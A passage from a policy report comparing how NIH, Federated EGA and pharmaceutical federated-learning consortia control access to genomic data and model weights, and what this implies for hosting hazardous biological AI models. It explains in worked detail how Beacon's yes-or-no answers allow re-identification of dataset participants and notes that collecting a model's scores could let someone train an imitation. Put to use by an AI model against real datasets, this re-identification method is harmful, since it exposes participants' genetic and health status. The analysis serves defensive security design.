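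### NIH: one approval, many copies

NIH maintains or supports 28 repositories of human genomic data and restricts access to 21 of them, according to GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025). The records don't include names, but someone with the right technical means might still work out whose they are.

A researcher who wants restricted data applies to a data access committee. The committee checks that the planned work fits what the participants agreed to, so it would turn down a company if the participants had consented only to non-profit research. It also considers whether the work could lead to discrimination against a group. *DS-PACK*, a paper on software for sharing such data, describes the next steps at dbGaP, one of the oldest repositories. The researcher and a representative of their institution confirm an agreement online, and the researcher can then download the files for a limited time.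 After a year they must delete their copies or renew.

In fiscal year 2023 the repositories received about 47,200 requests, and the committees approved around 78%. About 7% came from six countries that the US government considers a security concern, nearly all of them from China, and the committees approved these at about the same rate as the rest. In April 2024 NIH told the committees to refuse new requests from those countries. GAO reports that a few requests had raised doubts about the requester's identity. A committee that mainly judges a study's purpose is probably not well placed to notice a false identity.

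Researchers have reported long waits for data. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* describes a 2014 survey that included 80 people who had obtained data from dbGaP. Thirty said applying for and receiving the data took less than three months the first time, and another 30 said it took three to four months. Those who had applied more than once reported similar times for their latest request. Waits may have changed since then.

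The same survey found that institutions treated identical requests differently. Thirteen of the 80 needed approval from a full ethics board and 30 went through a quicker review, while 28 worked at institutions that waived the requirement or never had one. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* surveyed members of access committees around the world and found that procedures also vary there. One person handles a request at 11% of committees, while the full committee is involved at 37%. Unanimous agreement is required at 41%, a majority at another 41%, and the chair decides at 15%. An application that needs one person's approval at one committee could need the agreement of more than five at another. Most members (71%) also said that their job descriptions did not mention this work, which may explain some of the delay.

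### A security standard that institutions certify themselves

Since 25 January 2025, NIH has expected institutions that hold its restricted data to meet the security standard NIST SP 800-171. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote the standard for organisations that keep sensitive government information on their own computers. According to CASC (2025), an association of academic computing centres, the standard had previously applied mainly to universities with contracts from the Defense Department or NASA.

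NIH requires researchers to formally declare that their institution complies, but it does not inspect the institution before sending it data. Researchers who use a cloud company must make the same declaration about its systems, according to guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore. Researchers outside the United States who can't meet the American standard may use two international standards instead.

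Institutions also had some ways around the deadline. University of Delaware's *NIH Security Requirements for Human Genomic Data* (2025) says that researchers with older agreements could keep the old security terms until they renewed. NIH requires renewal every year, so most of these exemptions have probably expired. An institution that does not yet comply can still attest if it has a written plan for closing the gaps, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025), although misleading statements could bring penalties. COGR, an association of research universities, asked NIH for more time, according to its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). NIH refused, but said that institutions could deviate from individual requirements in some circumstances.

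An attestation can therefore mean that an institution meets the standard or is working towards it. There seems to be no public count of each group, but the request for more time suggests that many institutions were not ready.

The record of violations does not settle the question either. NIH gave GAO details of 40 violations it had confirmed between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were only failures to credit a database in a published paper. Seven were security breaches, such as a compromised server. In most of the others, researchers had done unapproved work, let unapproved people use the data or failed to remove identifying details. NIH learned of the violations from yearly reviews, whistleblowers and researchers who reported themselves. It did not check on its own initiative whether institutions encrypted the data or controlled who could reach their servers, so there were at least seven breaches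 and possibly more.

NIH (2025) then issued new standards for its repositories, which took full effect in February 2026. They require logs, audits and proof of users' identities, and a repository that cannot comply may move its data to one that can. GAO accepted the standards as fulfilling its recommendation that NIH monitor researchers more actively. The logs should show who downloaded which data, but once a file is on a university's server, NIH still relies largely on the university to protect it.

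NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to enrol at least a million people, does not let researchers download its data and makes them analyse it on a cloud platform. The platform alerts staff if somebody moves a large amount of data, and the programme audits users at random. Researchers may not publish results that describe fewer than 20 participants. A central platform still needs supervision. The health department's inspector general found in HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* that NIH had not made sure that the organisation running the programme's data centre limited users' access as the programme's policies required, or that it fixed weaknesses on time.

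### Federated EGA: national archives with a shared catalogue

The European Genome-phenome Archive opened in 2008 as a central store, run by the European Bioinformatics Institute in England and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Spain. Hospitals and national health programmes have since begun to produce much of the data. Depositing it centrally means sending it out of its country of origin. *Federated, governed, and interoperable?* (Tangaro, Chiara and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a source of friction with European privacy law.

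The federation now consists of the central archive and nine national archives, called nodes, according to EGA. Finland, Germany, Norway, Poland, Spain and Sweden joined in 2022, Portugal in 2023, Canada in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025.

*Federated EGA* (Curwin, Rinck and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Each node accepts data from one country and follows that country's law. The genome files stay at the node, which sends the central archive only descriptions of its datasets, with no personal data in them. The central archive gives each dataset a permanent identifier and lists it in the catalogue. A cancer researcher in Lisbon could find a Norwegian dataset in the catalogue, apply to the committee responsible for it and, if approved, get the files from the Norwegian node. The central archive also provides or relays the login service for the whole network and reviews each node's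 performance.

The files can still leave the country, because approved researchers anywhere may download them. According to EMBL's *A federated future to support genomic medicine*, a way to analyse data at several nodes without downloads is still under development. Federated EGA therefore has the same weakness as NIH's system, since even a well-run node can do little if a user is careless with downloaded files.

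Setting up the network has been slow. Healthcare Innovation's *European Genome-Phenome Archive Building Network for Data Sharing* (2022) reported the first agreements with national nodes in September 2022. The first datasets, from Poland, Norway and Sweden, became public about 17 months later, in February 2024, according to EMBL-EBI's *First datasets available in the Federated EGA Network*. EGA sets no deadline for new nodes because their progress depends on funding and on what each country has already built.

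According to *Federated EGA Node Operations Guidelines* (Kerry, Keane and colleagues, 2022), a node has to pay for legal advice, a helpdesk, an operations team, software developers, and computing power and storage in at least two places. The guidelines do not estimate the cost, but each country has to pay for its own version of nearly everything on the list. Tangaro and colleagues warn that funding often ends with individual projects, while an archive has to last much longer. Nodes also have to agree on how to describe their data, whereas a central archive can impose one format.

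Responsibility is also harder to assign. Tangaro and colleagues point out that after a breach, it may be unclear whether the data holder, the network's coordinators, the login provider or the researcher's institution is liable. A network of model hosts would need to settle this in its contracts before anyone received the weights.

| | NIH repositories | Federated EGA |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the main copy | A repository that NIH runs or supports | The node in the country that produced the data |
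| Who approves a user | An NIH committee | The committee responsible for that dataset |
| Where the user works | Usually on their own institution's computers | Usually on their own institution's computers |
| What one breach exposes | At a user's institution, the datasets it downloaded | At a node, the data from that country |

In January 2026 the federation added a third kind of member, the affiliate. This is an institution or research consortium that lists its data in the catalogue but stores the data and approves users itself. It can require researchers to work in an enclave instead of downloading the data. The new category makes it easier to join the federation but probably makes security vary more among members.

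### Passports: carrying one institution's vetting to another

A researcher who needs data from five nodes may have to prove the same facts to five committees. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that writes technical standards, created GA4GH Passports to avoid this repetition. A passport is a digital file of signed statements called visas. For example, a university can sign a visa confirming that the researcher works there, an ethics board can confirm that it approved the study, and an access committee can confirm that it has granted access.

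When the researcher applies to another repository, its software checks the digital signatures to confirm who made each statement and that nobody has altered it since. The repository can then accept the statements without repeating the checks behind them, if it trusts the organisations that signed them. A companion standard, the Data Use Ontology, turns the conditions of participants' consent into codes, which software can use to compare what a dataset allows with what the researcher plans to do.

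Neither standard shows that the original vetting was careful. Tangaro and colleagues note that hosts still have to agree to recognise each other's decisions, which is as much an institutional and political challenge as a technical one.

Vetting for hazardous models could become weaker if hosts recognised each other's decisions. Suppose, as before, that ten hosts each wrongly approve a particular malicious applicant 5% of the time, so that the chance of at least one approval is about 40%. If the hosts hold different material, one mistake exposes one host's share when they vet separately, but all ten shares when every host accepts any other host's approval. Requiring approvals from two hosts would cut the applicant's chance of gaining access to about 9%, if the hosts judged independently.

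A passport is safer when it contains facts, such as a confirmed identity or employer, and each host still decides who gets access. That would save honest researchers much of the paperwork. The shared login in Federated EGA also needs care, because an attacker who broke into it might be able to impersonate approved users at several nodes.

### What Beacon's yes-or-no answers gave away

GA4GH also created Beacon, a tool that helps researchers find useful data before they apply for it. The original version let users ask whether anyone in a dataset had a particular genetic variant, and returned only yes or no. Although users never saw a genome, researchers showed in 2015 that a series of these answers could reveal whether a particular person was in the dataset.

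The attacker needs that person's genetic data from another source, such as a DNA test. They pick rare variants the person has and ask about each one. Suppose the dataset covers 1,000 people and each variant occurs in one person in 10,000. If the person is not in the dataset, the chance that somebody else in it has a given variant is about 10%. The chance of getting five yeses by coincidence is less than 1 in 100,000, assuming that people inherit the variants independently and that no close relative is in the dataset. Five yeses are therefore strong evidence that the person took part. If everyone in the dataset has a particular disease, the attacker also learns that the person has it.

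This attack is harder on a larger dataset. Among 100,000 people, somebody would almost certainly have each of those variants, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from the same five answers and would have to ask about much rarer variants. Dividing data among small nodes that each answer separately can therefore make the attack easier, even though it limits how much a thief could steal from any one node.

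The second version of Beacon lets hosts give different users different levels of detail, such as less for the public than for approved researchers. It also allows more detailed questions, which makes those levels more important. Tangaro and colleagues cite later work on reconstructing genomes from a beacon's summary statistics and conclude that technical safeguards cannot remove the risk completely, so hosts still need contracts and penalties.

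The leak came through a shared query design, without anyone breaking into an archive, so stronger security at each archive would not have prevented it. Every host that used the original design had the weakness. The same could happen to a network of biological models with a common interface. A model that scores mutations reveals much more than a yes or no, and a user who collected enough scores might be able to train an imitation of it. Query limits would slow this down only if the hosts combined their counts of each user's queries.

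### NIH's rule for models trained on controlled data

A generative model can also leak its training data by reproducing parts of it. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) therefore treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including its weights, as a "data derivative" under the same restrictions as the data. Approved researchers may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they must renew the project if they want to keep using the model after it would otherwise close. They also may not enter controlled data into public AI tools.

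NIH described these as interim rules. In May 2025 it issued the *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, seeking ideas on how to limit leaks while still letting researchers share their models.

This rule is easy to apply because it depends on a model's training data, so nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. It could be adapted to pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which enclaves would not release any weights trained on the most hazardous data. Under NIH's rule, each approved collaborator can hold a full copy, and NIH has to trust them all to delete it.

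A rule based on training data also misses some dangerous models, such as one trained on public viral sequences. It can restrict harmless models too, if they learned from controlled data but memorised none of it. NIH wrote its rule to protect the people whose genomes are in the data, not to address biological weapons. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed limiting its genomic data sharing policy to human data, which would exclude viral genomes.

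The same proposal discusses a way to let people use restricted data without receiving it. Many genetic tests read only part of a genome, and an imputation server estimates the rest by comparing that part with a large collection of reference genomes. On the server that NIH uses as its example, researchers upload their partial data and get encrypted results back, but never receive the reference genomes. The server deletes the data after seven days.

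NIH does not currently let approved researchers build such servers themselves. It asked for comments by 18 March 2026 on allowing only those that are protected against known attacks, meet NIH's security standards, and are funded or operated by a federal agency. Running such a server is close to hosting a model behind an API, and NIH's conditions would be a reasonable starting point for deciding whether to add another host.

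### Why Federated EGA's record says little about copies of one model

Federated EGA partitions its holdings. Norway's node holds Norwegian data and Poland's holds Polish data, so a breach of one node exposes no data from the others. Using the earlier hypothetical figures (a 1% yearly chance of a breach at each site, and 100 units of harm if everything leaks), the central archive and the nine nodes together have about a 10% chance of at least one breach a year, but the expected harm is still 1 unit.

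This holds even if the shares are very unequal. The central archive has collected data since 2008 and probably still holds most of it. If it held 80% and the nodes divided the rest, the expected harm would still be 1 unit, because all the data would face the same 1% risk. Each archive's backup copy may raise that risk, but adding a tenth country to the network would not make the data held in Norway easier to steal.

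If the same ten organisations each hosted a full copy of one hazardous model, the expected harm would be nearly 10 units. Ten years without a serious leak from Federated EGA would show that its nodes were competent at guarding their own shares, which would help in choosing hosts, but the extra copies would still add risk. The federation has also had public datasets only since 2024, so its record is short.

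NIH's system resembles replicated hosting more closely, because many universities can download the same dataset. Its security record is less reassuring, with at least seven breaches in six years and no routine inspections to find others. Even this comparison is loose, because stolen genomes mostly harm the people they came from, while a stolen model could help someone harm people anywhere.

Federated EGA's design would work better for a collection of separate models. One institute could host a model of influenza viruses and another a model of coronaviruses. They could share a catalogue and an identity check, and a breach at one would not expose the other's model. Training a single model on both groups of viruses would require combining the data or using federated learning, which can leave each participant with a full copy of the weights.

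## Sharing the training or the weights of one model among institutions

A single model trained on both influenza and coronavirus data might be more useful than two separate ones, but the institutes that hold the data may be unable or unwilling to pool it. Drug companies have the same difficulty with trade secrets. Several use federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the changes to the model. This protects the data but not the finished model, because every participant normally gets a copy. Secret sharing splits the weights among several sites so that no site can run or leak the model alone.

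### Training without pooling the data

Federated learning repeats the same round many times:

1. A coordinating server sends every site the same version of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a while, which changes the weights slightly.
3. Each site sends its new weights, or just the changes, to the server. The data stays where it is.
4. The server averages what it receives and sends out the result, which starts the next round.

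The best-known way of averaging, called federated averaging, gives more say to sites with more data:

new weight = (n₁/N) × w₁ + (n₂/N) × w₂ + … + (n_K/N) × w_K

Here w₁ is the value of a weight after training at site 1, n₁ is the number of training examples at that site, and N is the total number of examples across all K sites. The server repeats the sum for every weight in the model. Suppose three laboratories have 1,000, 2,000 and 7,000 protein structures, and after a round their values for one weight are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The new value is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.34.

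Sites can also exchange updates after every training step, which takes more communication but keeps their copies of the model from drifting apart. Apheris, a company that runs federated networks for drug makers, has tested DiLoCo, a newer method that lets sites synchronise less often.

Although the data never leaves the institutions, the model updates they share can reveal some of it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) describes MELLODDY, a European project in which ten drug companies trained a model together. An attacker who saw one company's update could tell with more than 90% accuracy whether that company had used a particular chemical compound in training, which could reveal its business strategy.

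MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, which lets a server add up the updates without having access to any individual update. Suppose companies A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B agree on a random number, 10, which A adds to its update and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 20, and B and C with 7. The server receives 33, 2 and −23. These add up to 12, the same as the real updates, but the server cannot calculate any one company's update.

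A participant can still test the combined model and learn that some company used a particular compound in training. The test doesn't reveal which company as long as all of them take part in every round, but if one drops out, comparing the model before and after may identify that company.

Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that participants would follow the procedure but might try to learn each other's secrets. They thought sabotage unlikely because a company that corrupted the training would spoil its own model too. These assumptions are reasonable for drug companies, but the participant to worry about with a hazardous model wants the weights and can get them by following the procedure.

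### What the drug companies gained

MELLODDY's main training data consisted of about 100 million measurements from more than 40,000 laboratory tests on some 20 million compounds. Training also used about 2 billion measurements from cruder screening tests. Each company prepared its own data with shared software and removed chemical structures and test names before loading the data onto the platform.

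The companies ran different tests and did not want to reveal which ones. The model therefore had a shared part, the trunk, which learned from every company's data. Each company also had a private part, the head, which turned the trunk's output into predictions for that company's tests. At the end, each company had the same trunk and its own head.

All ten companies saw modest gains, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. On yes-or-no predictions, the shared model closed about 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score, so a company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 would reach about 0.71. On numerical predictions, it closed about 2% of the gap. The range of compounds for which the models could make confident predictions grew more, by a median of 12%.

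The present project is on protein structures. Academic researchers built OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, from public data. That data includes few structures of a protein with a drug attached, which are the ones drug designers need most. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports only about 10,600 public structures that contain an approved or experimental drug. Five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) worked with the AlQuraishi laboratory at Columbia University to train OpenFold3 further on 20,167 private structures.

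They then tested the model on 1,056 private structures held out of training. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the share of good predictions of where protein and drug meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%, and the share of drugs placed in the correct position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The model beat the best public model tested by about ten percentage points on both measures, and beat every version that a company had trained on its own data alone.

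These gains are not directly comparable with MELLODDY's far smaller ones. MELLODDY's figures compare the shared model with what each company could do alone, whereas the 16- and 18-point rises are relative to a model trained without private data. The test structures also came from the same five companies, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of protein. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, notes that the work has not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers cannot freely test the model.

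*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes FAITE, a similar pilot by five other companies for antibodies and other biological drugs. But according to BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than Big Tech infrastructure* (2026), it is an open question how many companies will join, since contributing valuable data also helps the other participants.

### Who ends up with a copy

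The companies that trained OpenFold3 own the resulting weights and receive the model. There were no plans to offer it outside the consortium, according to a Nature article quoted in Human Progress' *Drug Firms Are Building Their Own Version of AlphaFold*. A follow-on project, AISB Bind, will predict how tightly drugs bind to their targets. Federated training was due to start in September 2026, with final models expected in early 2027. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* says each of the four partners will get the model to run and adapt in its own environment.

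Federated training that gives each institution a copy of the model suits drug companies, which want to keep their data from competitors and use the model freely. For a hazardous model it would be close to the worst arrangement, because institutions that each held only part of the data would all end up with a model trained on all of it.

Suppose five institutes each hold a fifth of some dangerous data, each has a 3% chance of a breach in a year, and a leak of all the data would do 100 units of harm. While the data stay divided, the expected harm is 3 units a year (5 × 3% × 20). If the institutes train a model together and each keeps a copy, the chance that at least one copy leaks in a year is 14%. If the model is as dangerous as all the data combined, the expected harm rises to 14 units a year, more than four times as much, even if the data never leave the institutes.

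The coordinator can also hold a copy of the model. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a network in which hospitals keep their patients' data and send trained parameters to a cloud in Germany, where Apheris combines them into a global model. In MELLODDY, however, secure aggregation prevented the server from accessing the combined model.

Participants could agree that only one host will keep the finished model. Eli Lilly's TuneLab comes close to this, since other companies use Lilly's tools through its platform and in return let Lilly train the models on their data. But each site in a federated project needs a working copy of the model during training, and might not delete every file afterwards. Developers would do better to run the training inside a secure enclave at each site, where local staff cannot reach the weights.

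Federated training also conflicts with limits on how fast data can leave a site. In the OpenFold3 project, each company sent out an update of roughly 2 gigabytes every few minutes. Under a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, one update would take more than two days to send. The export ban that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for weights trained on high-hazard data would also seem to rule out ordinary federated updates.

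### Splitting the weights into shares

Secret sharing protects the weights themselves. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that three points determine a parabola but two do not. To split one weight among five sites so that any three can recover it, the developer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the weight's value and gives each site a different point on it.

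For a weight of 7, the curve might be 7 + 2x + x². The sites at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 then receive 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three can recover the weight by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and other sets of three use different multipliers. Two sites cannot, because a parabola through their two points could have any value at x = 0, where the curve equals the weight. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the weight.

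Each share is at least as large as the model's weights, so five sites would each store a file at least the size of the whole model. It is simpler to encrypt the model once, give every site the encrypted file and split only the short key that unlocks it.

If five sites each hold one share of the weights and each has an independent 3% chance of a breach in a year, a thief who needs three shares must breach at least three sites. There are ten ways to choose three sites out of five, so the chance of exactly three breaches is 10 × 0.03³ × 0.97², or 0.025%. The chance of three or more is about 0.03%, compared with a 14% chance of theft if all five sites hold full copies and 3% if a single site holds the only copy.

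The developer can choose a different threshold. Requiring more shares makes theft harder, but it also makes it more likely that too few sites will be available to assemble the model when someone needs it. The table assumes that each site is unavailable 2% of the time, independently of the others.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance of theft in a year | Time per year when too few sites are working |
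|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as full copies) | 14% | Almost none |
| 2 | 0.8% | Under a minute |
| 3 | 0.03% | About 40 minutes |
| 4 | 0.0004% | About 34 hours |
| 5 | 0.000002% | About 35 days |

Three of five looks like a good choice if breaches are independent, which the 0.03% figure depends on. If a single flaw could open all five sites and had a 0.5% chance of being exploited in a year, it would account for nearly all the risk. Running different software at each site is therefore worthwhile, as it is with partitioned holdings.

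A thief could also collect shares over several years. If the shares never change, the chance that at least three sites are breached within ten years is about 12%. The sites can reduce this risk by replacing their shares every year with points on a new curve that crosses the axis at the same value. Old and new shares can't be combined, so the thief would have to steal three within the same year, and the ten-year chance falls to about 0.3%. The sites must delete their old shares, but a forgotten share is much less dangerous than a forgotten copy of the model.

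### Running a model from its shares

Secret sharing protects the weights only while they stay split. If three sites send their shares to one computer to run the model, that computer holds the complete weights and needs as much protection as any single host. Reassembling the model for one day a month would help against a thief who gets in briefly, but not against one who breaks in and waits. Secret sharing works best for rarely used models or backups.

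The alternative is secure multiparty computation, in which the sites run the model on their shares without reassembling it. Some operations, such as addition, are easy, because each site can add its shares of two hidden numbers to get a valid share of their sum.

Multiplication is harder because the product of two hidden numbers that each lie on a parabola lies on a more complicated curve, which takes five points to fix. The sites must exchange messages to get back to ordinary shares. In the simplest version all five have to take part, so the model stops whenever any site is down, or about 35 days a year instead of 40 minutes on the figures above. Other versions let any three sites continue if the group has prepared suitable random numbers in advance.

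A neural network also compares numbers, for example to replace every negative value with zero. Checking whether a hidden number is negative takes several more exchanges.

If one run of a model needs 1,000 exchanges between sites, one after another, and each takes 20 milliseconds, the run takes at least 20 seconds, however fast the computers are. Scoring a mutation needs only two runs, which a scientist could easily tolerate. A model that writes a protein one letter at a time needs a run for each letter, so a 300-letter design would take at least 100 minutes, and 96 designs made one after another would take almost a week. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time needed to send the data itself, which may be considerable for a large model.

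Oldenhof and colleagues judged in 2022 that secure multiparty computation was less practical than federated learning for large amounts of data, because it needed so much extra computing. They were considering training on billions of measurements, and running a finished model takes much less computing. A host would need to time its own model before deciding whether to use the method, and would probably find it more acceptable for scoring than for design.

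Running a model jointly also improves oversight. No host can use the model in secret, since at least two others must take part in every run. Each query passes through several institutions, so a user who spreads suspicious requests over time is more likely to be noticed than in a network where each site sees only its own users. The method does not make the answers safer, so the hosts would still need output checks and query limits.

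### Hardware that hides the weights from the operator

Confidential computing is a way to run the complete model in one place while hiding it from the computer's administrators. A special processor keeps the model encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that they cannot read. The processor can also produce a signed statement of which program it has loaded, so whoever holds the decryption key can check the program before releasing the key.

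This would address one of the main worries about a host, that an administrator might copy the weights. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the hardware is not yet widely available to academic researchers, adds cost, and is complicated to fit into existing systems. They also consider keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project an unsolved and perhaps impossible problem. Scientists usually need to look at their data, and the hardware cannot determine whether a result is safe to show them.

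The host must also trust the processor's maker. A flaw in the processor's design could expose the weights at every site that uses it. An operator with physical access to the machine also has more ways to attack it than someone attacking over the internet.

Confidential computing would work well with secret sharing. One site could hold the encrypted model, while five institutions each held a share of the key. When the site started the model, its processor would show which program it was running, and three institutions would send their shares directly to the protected area. The model would run at close to normal speed. If the site had a 3% chance of a breach in a year and an intruder had a 10% chance of defeating the hardware, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 0.3%, compared with 3% for an ordinary single host.

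The model's availability would then depend mostly on that one site, since the other institutions would be needed only to start it. They could require a daily restart that needed their approval. This would give them a regular chance to stop a host they no longer trusted, but the model would be unavailable on any day when three of them could not respond.

In federated training, a delay at one institution can hold up all the others. In the OpenFold3 project, every company had to finish its part of a round before the next could begin, and Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* says that the cycle paused if one company's system could not run. A delay of 24 seconds per round at one company would add more than 40 minutes over 100 rounds. Each company had to reserve 16 high-end processors for the same month, and a company that was not ready had to wait for the next cycle.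 Before the main run, engineers found a memory fault in software used by the system that coordinated all five companies. The fault could have stopped the training everywhere at once.

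## Proposals for hosting biological models and pathogen data

Secret sharing and confidential computing can make a hosted model harder to steal, but someone still has to choose the host, approve users, read the logs and pay for it all. Since September 2025, several groups of researchers have proposed ways to divide these jobs. Some proposals would control the data that makes a model hazardous, and others would control the finished model. The researchers disagree most about how far to rely on universities to vet their own scientists.

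### Sorting pathogen data into five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling pathogen data, because measuring pathogens takes money and expertise, while the code and computing power to train a model are increasingly easy to get. They would sort new data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
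|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users who pass basic managed access |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Users with an approved project, inside an enclave |
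| 4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural strains | Users screened in advance, inside an enclave |

The scheme's name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated. Most biological data would stay at level 0. The scheme would cover only future data, and officials would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak so scientists could share results quickly.

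Each level adds to the controls of the level below. At level 1, the host keeps logs and limits how much data a user can request. Level 2 adds physical security keys and hidden marks in the data that would help investigators trace a leak. At levels 3 and 4, the host also plants decoy records that honest projects are unlikely to need, and watches for changes in how a person types. Some of these controls are not ready, because editing a sequence can damage a hidden mark and software needs months of records to learn one person's typing.

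Because of the ban on exporting weights trained on high-hazard data, whoever holds the data would also host every model that scientists train on it. If five enclaves held the same data, each could end up with its own hazardous model, and the risk would grow much as it does when one model is copied. The proposal does not settle how many enclaves there should be.

Restricting data could make it safer to publish some models. Restoring an open model's missing abilities takes suitable data, and Bloomfield and colleagues hope to restrict the most useful kind, measurements of what each viral variant does. This works only if models cannot learn to predict a virus's behaviour without those measurements. If genomes alone were enough, ordinary viral genomes at level 1 would become hazardous too, and moving them into enclaves would burden far more of virology.

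### A national board with local reviewers

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn these levels into rules. The board would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would specify which virus families, measurements and quantities of data belong at each level, and its rules would bind companies as well as scientists with federal grants.

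Scientists would classify a project's data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the Board itself would review the more worrying kinds of experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadlines and appeals are a response to NIH's access committees, whose decisions can take months and are hard to challenge.

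Most decisions would therefore fall to people who may work at the same institution as the applicant. Bloomfield and colleagues reject self-regulation from start to finish, because institutions may not be objective about their own research. They propose making the rules so specific that a committee has little to judge.

The draft's rules are still some way from clear. It criticises US policy for asking whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but uses the same two words in its own definitions of the levels. Clear rules would also do little about a committee that wants to help a colleague. If the committee accepted a classification that was too low, the Board might never hear of the project. Random checks by the Board would be an obvious addition.

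Congress would fund the enclave platform for small laboratories, and user fees could help cover its operating costs. If Congress did not act, NIH could issue an interim version, although NIH's rules normally apply only to the institutions it funds. Other countries would need similar rules because data can easily cross borders.

### Matching the checks to the model

Carter and Butchello apply a similar scale to the models. Their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative has four levels of risk, and the checks on a user depend on the model's risk level and the kind of access.

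| Risk level | Example | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will bind | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in the laboratory | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
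| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

An API lowers the requirement by one step because the host can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. The host might confirm an affiliation by checking an institutional email address. It might confirm a reason by holding a video call or asking for identification, then looking for publications or other signs that the person works in science. For a specific project, it would check the grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often also ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval for dangerous orders.

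Carter and Butchello's proposal is weakest where it allows downloads of level 4 models. If 50 approved groups each held a copy of a hazardous model and each had a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 40%. Carter and Butchello would forbid users to pass on models at levels 3 and 4, and suggest that a developer could instead keep the weights on protected computers that prevent downloads. They allow full access because other scientists need to test and build on published work. Protected computers could meet most of that need, so they look like the better default for level 4 models.

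Carter and Butchello expect many developers to need help from a platform, meaning an organisation that stores the tools and takes responsibility for who uses them. One kind of platform would serve an existing community, such as the researchers supported by one funder. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine research, has committed to building such a platform. Carter and Butchello think these platforms suit riskier tools because membership of the community would be some evidence that a user is legitimate. An independent platform open to everyone would suit the many low-risk tools, because users could compare them in one place.

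This would produce a federation with partitioned holdings, as long as users could not download the models. Vetting would still vary between hosts, because Carter and Butchello offer guidance instead of fixed rules and accept that decisions will rest on good-faith judgement. They want funders to pay for shared tools that would help hosts check users consistently.

### What developers said about running such a system

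Carter and Butchello based the framework partly on six case studies of organisations that had restricted access to biological tools or data, or were considering it. They then interviewed 15 more people and held a workshop in September 2025.

Small organisations worried about cost. One had built a tool for testing whether DNA companies' screening can recognise disguised sequences. It expected each applicant to take up staff time, and agreements and export rules to require legal fees. A small foundation that shares biological data had spent heavily on lawyers because contributors wanted different licence terms. It had no formal vetting and had so far dealt mainly with people it already knew, an approach that would be hard to continue with thousands of users.

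Two US national laboratories had few such problems. One reported no trouble with computing, licences or checking its collaborators. It shares some tools openly and others with vetted partners, and outsiders can use its combined laboratory and AI systems only in person and under supervision.

The other laboratory has a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and does not let outsiders use it. A federal agency describes a scenario, and the laboratory's staff run it and brief the agency on the results. This protects the model well, but the heavy computing creates a bottleneck, and few journals will publish results from a model that nobody else can examine.

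Interviewees doubted that a US government host would suit everyone. Foreign scientists and developers might find it hard to take part, and export controls complicate sharing across borders. One interviewee said some scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would lead to funding cuts or intimidation. These are the views of a small group, and the national laboratories were assessing their own abilities, but the laboratories do have resources that small developers seem to lack.

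### Universities that vouch for their scientists

Banks have to check who their customers are, refuse anyone on a sanctions list and look out for suspicious payments. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a similar system for biological AI. Their main reason is that software cannot reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so a host may do better to judge the person asking for it. The system has three tiers:

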